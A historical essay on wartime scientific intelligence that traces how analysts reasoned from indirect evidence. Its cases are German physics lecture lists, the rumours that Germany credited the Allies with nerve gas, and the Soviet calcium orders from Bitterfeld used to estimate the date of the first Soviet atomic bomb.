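Peierls thought a similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, and "not only because of the atomic energy". Radar and other war work had also taken many physicists. A German who read American lecture lists in 1942 would have found many of the usual names missing, but couldn't have told from this whether those physicists were building a bomb.

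Full lecture lists are therefore much stronger evidence against a crash atomic program than empty ones are for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country at war has a 5% chance of keeping its physicists teaching if it has a crash program, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. From a starting estimate of 50%, full lecture lists lower the probability of a crash program to 9%. Empty ones raise it only to 66%, because half of the countries without a program would also have empty lists.

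The 5% is the most debatable figure. Germany had a very large secret weapons program during these years, which produced the V-2 rocket, yet the physics lists still looked normal to Peierls. A rocket program can rely mostly on engineers, but a crash program for a bomb would have needed most of the country's few nuclear physicists. Their timetables were therefore informative about a bomb even though they did not reveal the rocket program.

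The lists also could not rule out a small program. A professor can lecture in the morning and measure neutrons in the afternoon, and much of the German uranium work was done this way, at about nine institutes whose directors set their own goals. Peierls could, however, rule out an effort like the later one at Los Alamos, which took physicists away from their universities for years.

The lists could also go out of date. Full lecture rooms in 1941 were evidence only about that year. If Germany had decided on a crash program in 1942, the first sign would have come a semester or two later, so Peierls's conclusion depended on having the latest issue of the journal.

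### Heavy water and uranium

Other evidence seemed to point towards a German bomb. In 1939 Germany stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, as Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt in a letter he wrote with Szilard. When the Germans occupied Belgium in 1940, they captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide, at a refinery in Oolen. The British also learned that Germany was trying to increase production at the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, then the world's only large source of heavy water.

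Heavy water was a much better procurement trace than uranium. The German army could have seized uranium in Belgium simply because it was in the warehouses, and a government preparing for war may stop exporting a metal ore for many reasons. Heavy water, which is water made with deuterium, had hardly any ordinary customers, so anyone who wanted it by the tonne was almost certainly trying to build a reactor. The Germans wanted it for that purpose after giving up on carbon.

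But a reactor can supply plutonium for a bomb only after its builders have made it work, enlarged it, and learned to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. The quantities of heavy water also suggested a modest project. Houghton puts the plant's output at an estimated 120 kilograms a month, or about 1.4 tonnes a year, and a reactor of this kind needs several tonnes. In Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), the writer Peter Watson adds that the heavy water went to only two addresses.

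So the heavy water was consistent with the lecture lists. It showed that Germany was working on uranium, and they showed that the work wasn't taking up most of its physicists. Evidence of large factories would have changed that assessment, but Houghton reports that the British found nothing to connect the scientists and the raw materials to an industrial effort on the scale a bomb required.

Watson also relies on the fact that British codebreakers who read German messages sent on the Enigma cipher machine learned about rockets, submarines, jets and long-range bombers, but nothing about atomic work. He concludes that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that Germany would have no bomb, and let the Americans work on in ignorance until the end of 1943. The absence of atomic work from the messages was evidence against a program, but perhaps only weak evidence, because a bomb program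 can stay inside laboratories and factories until its first explosion, while rockets need test flights that people can see and field units have to report. "Knew" is also too strong, since on Houghton's account the British kept looking for the missing link to industry until the end of the war.

### Why the Americans expected a German bomb

American scientists had much less to go on in 1942, so they estimated German progress from their own schedule. Harold Urey, the chemist who discovered heavy water, assumed that the Germans had a year's start and were at least as efficient. An American plant to separate uranium isotopes would take two years, so he thought Germany should have one by the summer of 1943. Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, warned in June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Both estimates moved the American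 schedule forward by a guess and contained almost no information about Germany.

The information that did arrive was often bad. Szilard reported that the Germans might already have a chain reaction. He had heard this from a friend in Switzerland, who had heard it from a German physicist's son, who had heard it from his father. Weeks later Compton cited "apparently reliable information" to the same effect. Germany never achieved a chain reaction, but that year some scientists in Chicago were so sure of a radioactive attack at Christmas that they sent their families to the country.

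Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, tried a more systematic method. A plant that made bomb material would use a great deal of electricity, so he looked for unexplained growth in German power stations. He found none large enough, but he realised that such a plant could draw on the existing grid without a new power station nearby. The search therefore had little chance of finding a real plant, and he rightly took little comfort from its failure. In December 1942 he told the vice president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff that almost no real information was available, and that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

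The Americans also had German journals, smuggled out through neutral countries, with articles by prominent physicists on atomic physics and isotope separation. American censorship covered the same subjects, so Germany's openness about them was fairly good evidence that it had no urgent program. According to Houghton, American scientists instead decided that the openness was a trick. They also took the shortage of intelligence about German uranium work as a sign of exceptional secrecy, because plenty was coming out about the rockets. They were treating both silence and publication as evidence for a bomb, which the rules of probability don't allow. Peierls's lecture lists would have helped correct this error, since they would have been hard to fake.

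The two governments disagreed partly because they had different files. The British had been collecting material since 1940. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, took over atomic intelligence only in the autumn of 1943, and his officers made contact with their British counterparts that winter. Their best new witness, Niels Bohr, then made matters worse. After escaping from Denmark, he told Major Robert Furman, Groves's head of foreign intelligence, about a visit from Heisenberg in September 1941. He may have told Furman what he later wrote in an unsent letter, that everything was being done in Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, to develop atomic weapons. Although Bohr was an excellent physicist reporting a conversation at first hand, he had been given, or had formed, a badly wrong impression of the program's scale.

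Groves had a different reason for assuming the worst. Without positive knowledge to the contrary, he wrote, the Americans had to suppose that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. In a passage quoted by Nuclear Museum, he called any other assumption "unsound and dangerous". This is defensible as a rule for action, because even a 5% chance of Hitler getting the bomb first would justify a great deal of effort. The British also acted on the danger, sending commandos who wrecked the heavy-water cells at Vemork in February 1943. But Groves's rule doesn't estimate how likely a German bomb was. An official who follows it will keep preparing for one, whatever the lecture lists show, until someone can inspect the laboratories.

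### What the Alsos mission found

Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies into Italy in late 1943 and later into France and Germany. Its scientific chief from May 1944 was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the Germans personally. He had taken no part in the American bomb project, so he could reveal nothing about it if the Germans caught him. He proposed to study, among other things, which university courses received special emphasis in enemy territory, which was similar to what Peierls had been doing from a distance.

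Documents the Allies captured in Strasbourg showed how small and slow the German work was. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Goudsmit had concluded by November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to have one in a reasonable time. Peierls recalled that American concern remained intense even then. It ended only when Alsos captured the remaining laboratories and the scientists in the spring of 1945.

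German officials had considered a bomb and decided against a large program. Heisenberg addressed some of them in February 1942, and the text of his talk, in Heisenberg and Cassidy's *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995), shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain the material for one. That June he met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the heads of military procurement. According to a reader's letter printed in The New York Review of Books in 1971, Heisenberg excited his audience by telling them that a bomb the size of a pineapple could destroy a city, then disappointed them by adding that Germany couldn't afford to make one at that time.

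Peierls's phrase "early in the war" suggests that he first read the lists before these meetings. If so, he was right about a program whose future was still undecided. Had Heisenberg answered differently, physicists might have left their teaching posts for weapons work by 1943. The earlier inference would still have been reasonable, but it would have been dangerous to rely on it without checking the later lists.

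### The Farm Hall recordings

From July 1945 the Allies held ten German physicists for six months at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Britain and the United States released the transcripts in 1992. They are an imperfect source because the listeners transcribed only what they thought important, then reused the disks, and because most of what survives is in English translation (*The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, Physics Today, 2022).

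On 6 August the physicists heard about Hiroshima, and many didn't believe it. Heisenberg at first thought the announcement was a bluff. His wartime estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb had ranged from about 15 kilograms to many tons. He worked the problem through only after hearing the news, and reached a reasonable figure about a week later. Peierls, who had known since 1940 that a bomb would need only kilograms, thought Heisenberg had never tried seriously before because the question had seemed academic. A crash program could hardly have gone on for years without settling how much uranium-235 a bomb required.

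Some writers have used the transcripts to argue that Heisenberg kept the bomb from Hitler, others that he was a nationalist who would gladly have built it. This long dispute is about motives, so it matters little for judging Peierls's inference. The lecture lists would have looked the same whether the physicists thought a bomb was too difficult, misunderstood it or held back on purpose. Physics Today reports that historians generally saw the transcripts as confirming Walker's 1989 conclusion that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project. German officials and scientists had believed that nuclear weapons would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly.

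Peierls was also right about the two men he named, Heisenberg and Wirtz. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker describes Heisenberg as one of the most important scientists in German uranium research and writes that Wirtz designed reactor experiments under him.

The Germans could have tried the same exercise on their enemies, but there is little sign that they did. Walther Gerlach, who had administered the German project in its last phase, told his companions at Farm Hall two days before Hiroshima that a British officer had asked what they knew about uranium work in enemy countries. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes his answer as "Absolutely nothing". Peierls thought it had never occurred to the Germans that anyone else might be ahead.

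## Why Germany thought the Allies had nerve gas

German officials suspected almost nothing about the American bomb, but they credited the Allies with nerve-agent weapons that the Allies did not have. In the 1930s the German chemical company I.G. Farben discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while researching insecticides. Sarin, which is deadlier, followed. Both are organophosphorus compounds, a large class of carbon compounds that contain phosphorus. Germany later filled thousands of tons of shells and bombs with tabun. According to *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history (Kleber and Birdsell 1966), the Germans apparently believed that the Allies had discovered new gases too.

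The usual explanation is an argument from silence. According to *A History Of Chemical Warfare* (Goebel, 2023), German chemists had seen papers on toxic organophosphorus compounds in the world's journals for decades, but at the start of the war all mention of the subject disappeared from the American scientific press. The Germans assumed that military censors had removed it and took this as a sign that the Americans had nerve gas. In this account, the censors were actually protecting DDT, a new insecticide that the army needed in malarial regions.

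There is little evidence that this happened. If it did, it was a false alarm produced by the same reasoning that led Flyorov to the right answer about fission.

### Where the DDT story comes from

In 1971 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute already described the story as often quoted, but its history of chemical weapons (SIPRI, 1971) cites only one source for it, Brown's *Chemical Warfare* (1968). That book, published 23 years after the war, is the earliest reliable source to which the story can be traced. SIPRI doesn't name any German who drew the inference or any journal that stopped publishing relevant research. Kleber and Birdsell (1966) don't mention DDT when they discuss why Germany never used gas.

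Accounts also differ on the details. According to SIPRI, the Americans stopped referring publicly to insecticide work. Kirby writes in *Nerve Gas*, an article for the US Army's chemical branch, that the Germans misread British censorship of pesticide research. Goebel writes that organophosphorus compounds disappeared from American journals, and he wrongly includes DDT among these compounds.

DDT contains chlorine but no phosphorus, so keeping it secret would have given nobody a reason to withhold papers on organophosphorus compounds. This is a serious objection to Goebel's version but a weaker one to SIPRI's. I.G. Farben had found tabun while looking for insecticides, so a German chemist who noticed that the Americans had gone quiet about insecticides in general might well have wondered whether they had found tabun too.

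The dates are also a problem for some versions. According to *Now It Can Be Told*, an account of DDT's development, the Swiss firm Geigy told the American military attaché in Berne about DDT in August 1942. Time's *Science* column of 12 June 1944 reported that American government scientists had begun experimenting with it by 1942, and that the censors had cleared the subject for publication the week before. By then, its use against typhus had been an open secret for several months. American secrecy about DDT therefore lasted about two years at most, and began too late to explain papers that disappeared at the start of the war.

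The substance itself was not much of a secret either. A German student had first made it in 1874 and described it in a German chemical journal, and Geigy had tried it on Swiss potato beetles in 1939. The Americans could hide only how well it worked and how much of it they were making.

These accounts also don't give the number of insecticide or organophosphorus papers published before or during the war, so it isn't clear that there was an unusual silence for the Germans to notice. With fission, anyone can count the papers in *Physical Review* and see when they stopped. Someone could do a similar count for these subjects using the abstracting journals and compare it with the rest of American chemistry.

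### What Ambros told Hitler

There is better evidence for a different line of reasoning. Otto Ambros, a chemist on the board of I.G. Farben, directed the armaments ministry's committee on chemical weapons from 1943. After the war the Americans tried him with other managers of the company, and the published record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal includes his account of a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943.

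Ambros presented a table showing what the General Staff wanted, what the factories were making and what was in stock. For most types of gas, Germany had less than half of what the generals had asked for. Hitler asked about the Allies' supply. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more of it than Germany could. Hitler accepted this but said Germany had a special gas, tabun, and that "in this we have a monopoly". Ambros answered that he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad".

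His reasons all came from published information. He said that tabun had been publicised as early as 1902 and that both tabun and sarin appeared in patents. He added that if Germany used them, other countries would very soon be able to copy them and make far more. He didn't mention missing papers, American censorship or insecticides.

Ambros didn't mention DDT, which is some evidence against the popular story. He was explaining to Hitler, and later to a court, why he thought the Allies knew about tabun, and a sudden halt in American publications would have supported his case. But he may not have known about the halt, or may have left it out of a short answer, so other Germans could still have made the inference.

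Ambros's argument was reasonable up to a point. SIPRI lists among its sources a British patent that I.G. Farben itself had applied for in July 1935, covering a related class of phosphorus compounds. A competent foreign chemist could have started from that patent. According to SIPRI, German officers reasoned similarly that the Soviet Union must have nerve gas, because Kazan had a long-established school of organophosphorus chemistry.

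Published chemistry of this kind is evidence that a country could have found nerve agents, but not that it did. Old journals and patents describe thousands of compounds that no one has tested as weapons. DDT had been in the literature for more than sixty years before a chemist at Geigy noticed that it killed insects. Ambros's warning that the Allies could copy tabun required only that they could have found nerve agents, though he may have overestimated how quickly they could copy it. The Americans captured German nerve agents in 1945 and, by Goebel's account, didn't build a plant to make an ingredient for sarin until 1953, though they were in much less of a hurry by then than they would have been in 1943.

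### Did Ambros lie?

HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* (2011) sets out the view of Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor at Canisius College in New York, that Ambros deceived Hitler on purpose. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. I.G. Farben patented it before the war, but the patent was secret, and as a board member Ambros must have known that. Ambros's superior was the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who opposed gas warfare. Dinan believes Speer brought Ambros to the meeting so they could talk Hitler out of using tabun.

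The literature search is itself an argument from silence, and a fairly good one. Chemists index their journals carefully, so a paper on tabun from 1902 would probably have turned up. Its absence is good evidence that Ambros was wrong about 1902, but it doesn't show that he knew he was wrong. He could have been thinking of a related compound, or repeating something one of the company's chemists had told him. His remark about patents was also partly true, since there was a British one from 1935.

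Ambros could easily have made an honest mistake, because other Germans shared his belief. SIPRI reports that Germany "could not believe" that the Allies lacked nerve gases like its own. Some of those Germans may have got the idea from Ambros, the leading expert, so their agreement isn't fully independent. But the worry about Kazan came from different facts, which pointed to the same conclusion.

Ambros's behaviour at his trial also counts against Dinan. He wanted credit for helping to keep Germany from using gas, and he told the court that he and Speer had opposed another attempt to start gas warfare in August 1944. Saying that he had tricked Hitler would have helped his case. Instead, when his lawyer asked whether his point of view had been objective, he said yes. He might have had reasons to hide a lie, such as not wanting the judges to think him a liar, but a sincere error seems more likely.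 Neither reading is certain, because nearly everything known about the exchange comes from Ambros himself, some years later and in his own defence.

The conversation probably mattered less than HistoryNet suggests when it says that the lie, if it was one, may have changed the course of the war. Those at the meeting also discussed an army plan to expand tabun production, which went ahead for a few months before the army withdrew it. And even if Germany alone had nerve agents, it had a strong reason not to start gas warfare, because the Allies had plenty of mustard gas and, later in the war, control of the air. Churchill had promised in May 1942 to use gas on Germany if the Germans used it on the Russians. SIPRI reports that 25 million Germans still had no gas mask in 1945. Speer said at Nuremberg that sensible army people had thought gas warfare insane because of Allied air superiority and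 the unprotected German cities.

### What the Allies were hiding

Allied chemists did have secrets about organophosphorus compounds. Bernard Saunders led British research on toxic ones and found the nerve agent DFP, which Goebel describes as much less deadly than tabun or sarin. The Americans also worked on these compounds, and SIPRI cites a 1946 summary of American wartime research on chemical weapons that has a chapter on phosphorus compounds.

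If a German chemist did notice a gap in the organophosphorus literature, he could have been right that the Allies were hiding something, and even about which compounds they were studying, but wrong to conclude that they had an equivalent of tabun. Secrecy about fission in 1940 likewise did not mean that anyone had an atomic bomb.

Wartime secrecy also makes the absence of published papers very weak evidence of an Allied nerve gas program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Allies had a 95% chance of withholding organophosphorus papers if they had nerve gas, and an 85% chance if they were only doing exploratory research. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1. A German who began at 50% confidence would move to 53%, and one who began at 80% would move to 82%. His final confidence would depend almost entirely on his initial estimate, and German chemists probably started high. They knew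 that nerve agents existed and that their own had come out of ordinary insecticide research, so it must have seemed natural that someone else had found them too.

That expectation affected how the Germans interpreted physical evidence. They captured Allied gas masks whose charcoal contained unfamiliar additives. The Allies had included these because they were preoccupied with hydrogen cyanide, a gas chemists had known about for generations. According to SIPRI, the Germans took the additives as a sign of a new class of weapon they had not heard of. The masks did show that the Allies were concerned about gas, but they were at least as consistent with an old gas as with a new one.

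Germany handled another gas scare better because doctors could examine the dead. A British raid on Kassel in October 1943 killed more than 5,000 people. Many of the bodies had turned such strange colours that officials at first thought the bombers had dropped poison gas, and preparations for retaliation began. Post-mortems ruled this out and showed that most of the victims had died from carbon monoxide and lack of oxygen in the fires. Nobody in Germany had an equally direct way to check whether the Allies had nerve gas.

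### The reports the Allies discounted

The Allies made the opposite mistake. In June 1942 a US War Department bulletin, Tactical and Technical Trends' *Nerve Gas* (1942), passed on unconfirmed reports from several sources that the Germans had used a so-called "Nerve Gas" in Russia. The army's Chemical Warfare Service commented that American chemists knew of no agent that had the reported properties and was practical to make, but that it was still investigating because the rumours persisted.

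The reports were right that such a gas existed but wrong about its use in Russia, since Germany never used its nerve agents in battle. An intelligence officer who checked the story by looking for gas casualties on the Russian front would have found none, and might also have dismissed the claim that the gas existed.

The chemists' comment was also a weak argument from silence, because the Germans kept their nerve-gas work secret. Each side in effect judged the other's research by its own. The Germans assumed that the Allies also had nerve agents, and the Americans, who had none, found it hard to believe that Germany did.

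Allied intelligence had some excuse for doubting reports of new German gases. According to SIPRI, it frequently heard about gases with astounding properties and rated the reports low in reliability. Some other information about German gas was plainly bad. Before the invasion of France, intelligence agencies reported stocks of it there, but Kleber and Birdsell write that Allied troops found none until they reached Germany.

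Rating each report separately can hide how strong the evidence is when the reports are combined. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5% chance that Germany has a nerve gas, and judges each rumour only 1.2 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. One rumour raises his estimate to 6%, a change that hardly seems worth reporting. Ten independent rumours would raise it to about 25%. If all ten repeat a single story, he should stay at 6%, so it would have been worth finding out where the rumours came from. The Chemical Warfare Service was right to keep investigating, but neither the British nor the Americans worked out what the gas was.

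By late summer 1944 the Americans had grown confident about gas in general. *Poison Gas Boomerang for Germans*, a newspaper report of 1 September, mentioned large orders for gas components at factories in Bohemia and northern Italy. This procurement trace was a poor guide to new weapons, because mustard gas would also have needed large orders. According to the same report, the War Department wasn't worried, because it thought the Allies were better prepared for gas warfare than the Germans. Some officials doubted that Germany would use gas, since it had not used it during the invasion, its best opportunity. That was a fair inference about German intentions, but it didn't help establish what Germany had, because a government that feared retaliation would have held back tabun as readily as mustard gas.

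In April 1945 the Allies captured ammunition filled with tabun, which showed that Germany had a nerve agent. According to SIPRI, many of their experts were still unimpressed by it, and they recognised the importance of nerve agents only after finding the German work on sarin.

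## Calcium shipments and the first Soviet bomb, 1945–1949

The Allies had learned little from German orders for gas components in 1944, but in 1946 American and British analysts came across a Soviet order for calcium that had almost no innocent explanation. They correctly concluded from it that the Soviet Union was trying to build large reactors to make plutonium. But the date they thought most likely for the first Soviet bomb was almost four years too late.

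The first tip came in December 1946, when a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin. His plant, at Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone of Germany, had once belonged to I.G. Farben. He reported that the plant had just started producing 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day, and that trucks took it away every afternoon in boxes labelled for Zaporozhe in Ukraine. He believed that calcium was a "slowing agent" used in making atomic explosive. His report reached the foreign intelligence section of the American bomb project, which was about to move to the CIA's predecessor. Henry Lowenhaupt, a scientist in the section, described what followed in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973), an article for the CIA's classified journal. The engineer was wrong about the slowing, but Lowenhaupt and his colleagues knew that calcium could be used to make uranium metal.

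### Why the calcium pointed to uranium

Reactors of that period ran on uranium metal. One way to make it is to heat uranium oxide with calcium, which binds oxygen more strongly than uranium does and leaves the metal behind. The Berlin company Auergesellschaft had made uranium this way for the German wartime project. Nikolaus Riehl, who led that work, left for the Soviet Union with his team in 1945.

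Calcium also had ordinary uses, so the analysts tried to work out how much those uses required. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95% pure calcium, which manufacturers of radio tubes used to remove the last traces of oxygen and nitrogen. It had also made about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, and the German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. In the United States, customers outside the atomic program took only 3 to 5 tons a year. British analysts made their own survey of Britain and the Continent to check that they hadn't missed a large ordinary use.

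By mid-January 1947 the Americans had learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month. That was a lot, but the quantity alone didn't prove that the calcium was for a bomb program. A country rebuilding its railways might conceivably want that much ordinary calcium, and the first Soviet orders, in April 1946, had asked for calcium of more or less ordinary quality.

The purity was much harder to explain. In November 1946 Bitterfeld received a specification that limited each impurity according to how strongly it absorbs neutrons. Later specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. Minute amounts of boron in uranium can stop a chain reaction, but such impurities make no difference in a railway bearing. The plant had to distil its calcium to meet the limits, and German industry had never needed distilled calcium on anything like this scale.

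A Bitterfeld engineer later sold the Americans his research papers and gave them samples. Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, analysed these and found the distilled calcium good enough for American reactors.

### Following the calcium to Elektrostal

The analysts had more trouble finding out where the calcium went. Over several years they heard about shipments to Leningrad and plans for calcium plants in Magnitogorsk, Kiev and Dzerzhinsk. Zaporozhe, the address in the first tip, turned out to be where the Soviets were sending equipment from Bitterfeld's magnesium plant.

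They settled on Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow, because several largely separate sources pointed there. The Soviets had flown a German scientist, Adolf Krebs, to Moscow for a job interview. He turned the job down, fled to the West and reported that Riehl was making uranium at Elektrostal on a production scale. Riehl's letters usually gave a Moscow post office box as the return address, but his former secretary mentioned one from October 1946 with an Elektrostal postmark. An older British report recorded carloads of uranium ore going to the town from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. A source with access to Bitterfeld's records supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947.

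In an earlier article, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967), Lowenhaupt wrote that this document proved "beyond question" that Elektrostal had a factory making uranium metal in quantity. That seems fair. Any one clue could have been a mistake, but it's hard to think of another reason to bring uranium ore, reactor-grade calcium and Germany's leading maker of uranium metal to the same town.

The Germans' letters remained useful even after Soviet censors became strict, because the censors let descriptions of the weather through. In 1951 British analysts were looking for a group of biophysicists under Hans Born. They compared the weather in the group's letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days, and after about a dozen comparisons only one stretch of the Urals matched. One writer had also described his train journey, and the analysts used timetables to narrow the location to the area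 around Kyshtym. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was nearby, but the Soviets had already tested the bomb in 1949.

### From tons of calcium to reactors

Analysts also used the calcium to estimate the size of the program. Riehl needed two calcium atoms for every uranium atom, whether he started from uranium dioxide or the fluoride. A uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium can produce at most about three tons of uranium. The analysts assumed roughly two, which left room for waste. At that rate, 30 tons of calcium a month would produce about 60 tons of uranium, or 720 tons a year.

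The analysts then compared this with Hanford, the American plutonium works in Washington State. Two 250-megawatt reactors like those at Hanford would need about 200 tons of uranium to fill them and 500 tons a year to keep them running. In a report of 1 June 1947, they wrote that the calcium seemed to indicate two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts.

The estimate was about right for the scale the Soviet program later reached, but too high for its first production reactor, which the Americans learned in 1956 had a power of only 100 megawatts. More reactors soon followed, and by the mid-1950s the total power had reached perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts. Lowenhaupt thought he and his colleagues had overlooked a clue to this growth. Bitterfeld's engineers had designed a plant for the Soviet Union to make calcium chloride, the raw material for calcium, and their plans allowed for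 doubling its size.

### Why the analysts believed the geologists

The June 1947 report also contained a reason to doubt the calcium figures. The analysts thought the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide available and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which together would have lasted less than four years at 720 tons of metal a year. They concluded that the ore could not support a project of this size. The mismatch remained in mid-1949, when the stock of distilled calcium was enough for 1,500 tons of uranium but the ore estimates suggested 850 tons, or 1,320 at most.

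The analysts generally trusted the ore figures, which came largely from prewar geological surveys. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, suggests they did so because most were scientists, used to hard data and uneasy with information from spies. Lowenhaupt called it hubris. It was a poor choice, because by 1948 a British agent at Bitterfeld was supplying monthly shipping statistics, box by box, while the surveys did not cover deposits that Soviet geologists had found since.

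The calcium order was evidence about the Soviet ore supply, because Soviet planners knew much better than Western geologists how much uranium to expect. They might have ordered too much calcium, but probably not year after year. The ore shipments that the British had found, one ten-ton rail car from Jáchymov every ten days, came to about 30 tons a month. Even if that had been pure uranium, it would have used only half of Riehl's capacity. The rest of the ore had to be coming from somewhere that analysts weren't watching, or weren't counting properly.

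A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate put Soviet production of uranium oxide at 570 to 850 tons a year, more than four-fifths of it from outside the Soviet Union. Occupied Saxony supplied 250 to 400 tons and Czechoslovakia 200 to 250. According to Steury, the Soviets had also been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946, but Western analysts had no direct evidence that these deposits existed.

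Houghton instead attributes the failure to a lack of central control. As Jackson summarises the argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, the American effort against Germany succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and nobody had that control over the effort against the Soviet Union. Better organisation might have helped with other things, but it can't explain this mistake, because the calcium and ore figures were in the same report and its authors saw that they conflicted.

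### The estimates

The analysts described their confidence in words and gave no percentages.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | "at some time between 1950 and 1953" | no single date |
| June 1947 | January 1950, "the absolute lower limit" | none given |
| December 1947 | "almost certain" not before 1951 | "doubtful" before 1953 |
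| July 1948 | mid-1950, "remotely possible" | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy water | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury points out that estimates of the date had become more precise but less accurate. The first estimate, a single paragraph based on very little evidence, was closer than most of those made after three years of collecting evidence.

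The July 1948 entry comes from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Harry Truman. The agency had concluded that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves were too low, so it raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950. It kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. If the agency had expected a late bomb because the Soviets were short of ore, the higher estimate of reserves should have brought that date forward.

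An American weather plane picked up radioactive traces of the test on 3 September, on a flight from Japan to Alaska. This was the new detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had natural causes, according to Burr (2009). On 20 September, CIA analysts who evidently hadn't heard about the detection produced a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

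The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which his agency had called remotely possible. The committee's chairman responded by reading the mid-1953 estimate aloud. A week later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) compared the test only with the mid-1950 date.

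The June 1947 report shows that analysts considered the Bitterfeld information but gave it too little weight, although Burr writes that the CIA's estimating office failed to consider it. Lowenhaupt credits the analysts' early findings with encouraging the Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one, a decision that required knowing only that a program existed.

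### Why the tonnage could not give a date

Even with correct ore figures, the calcium shipments would have been a poor guide to when the first bomb would be ready, because a first bomb needs so little calcium. Filling one Hanford-sized reactor took about 100 tons of uranium. The analysts assumed that each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so the first load would produce 20 to 40 kilograms, enough for at least three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Making that much uranium would take about 50 tons of calcium, less than two months of the Soviet order. The slow steps were building the reactor, running it and extracting the plutonium, none of which required supplies from Bitterfeld.

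The specifications did contain one good clue about timing. The strict limits of November 1946 came from theory, and in February 1947 the Soviets replaced them with more realistic ones, evidently after an experiment. The analysts guessed that the Soviets had measured neutrons in a small mock-up. In fact the first Soviet research reactor had started running on December 25, 1946, though the analysts thought it had started in mid- to late 1947.

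That error explains most of why the "absolute lower limit" of January 1950 was wrong. The analysts had assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets would move at the American pace. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor in December 1942 to their first test, and January 1950 is 31 months after the June 1947 report. Counting 31 months from Christmas 1946 gives late July 1949, about a month before the Soviet test.

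The close match is partly luck, since the Soviets had poorer ore but also had spies in the American project and knew that a bomb would work. The supposed worst-case date was still more accurate than the "most probable" one. The Soviets had started work during the war, and a later RAND report quoted by Time suggested that the real surprise was how long they took.

The mid-1951 date in the last estimate depended on treating a lack of rumors as evidence that the Soviets weren't using graphite in their reactors. By then the Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program but, according to the State Department note, "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviets making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. If the Soviets were using only heavy water, they couldn't have enough plutonium before mid-1951. But their first reactors used graphite. The Americans had no equivalent of Bitterfeld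 for graphite, so they had little reason to expect rumors even if the Soviets were making plenty of it.

The committee considered a graphite reactor possible, and the strict purity specifications for the calcium suggested one, since graphite reactors tolerate far fewer impurities than heavy-water reactors. This wasn't conclusive, because the Americans used equally pure uranium in both types and assumed that the Soviets might do the same.

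### What makes a purchase diagnostic

Few purchases reveal as much as the calcium did. Bitterfeld also needed vacuum pumps for its stills, and the Americans blocked Soviet orders for them. But many industries use vacuum pumps, so an order for them would have been poor evidence of a reactor program. The central question in the 2002 dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes was also whether they had another use.

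In 1952 and 1953 the CIA found that the Soviet atomic office in Berlin was arranging to buy several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year. The mesh's only likely use in an atomic program was in the porous barriers that separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and it had few uses outside one. It was harder to estimate the program's scale from the mesh than from calcium, because chemistry fixes how much uranium a ton of calcium can produce, while the amount of barrier made from a given area of mesh depends on the design and on how much the factory wastes. The Americans learned both only after German scientists who had helped set up the barrier factory came home in 1955.

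It also mattered that outsiders could monitor the seller. Engineers at the Bitterfeld plant could leave for the western zones, and some took production reports with them. The plant probably supplied most of the calcium the Soviets used at first. A 1938 Soviet paper on founding a calcium industry, which the American company Union Carbide had in translation, convinced the analysts that the Soviet Union had no sizeable calcium industry of its own.

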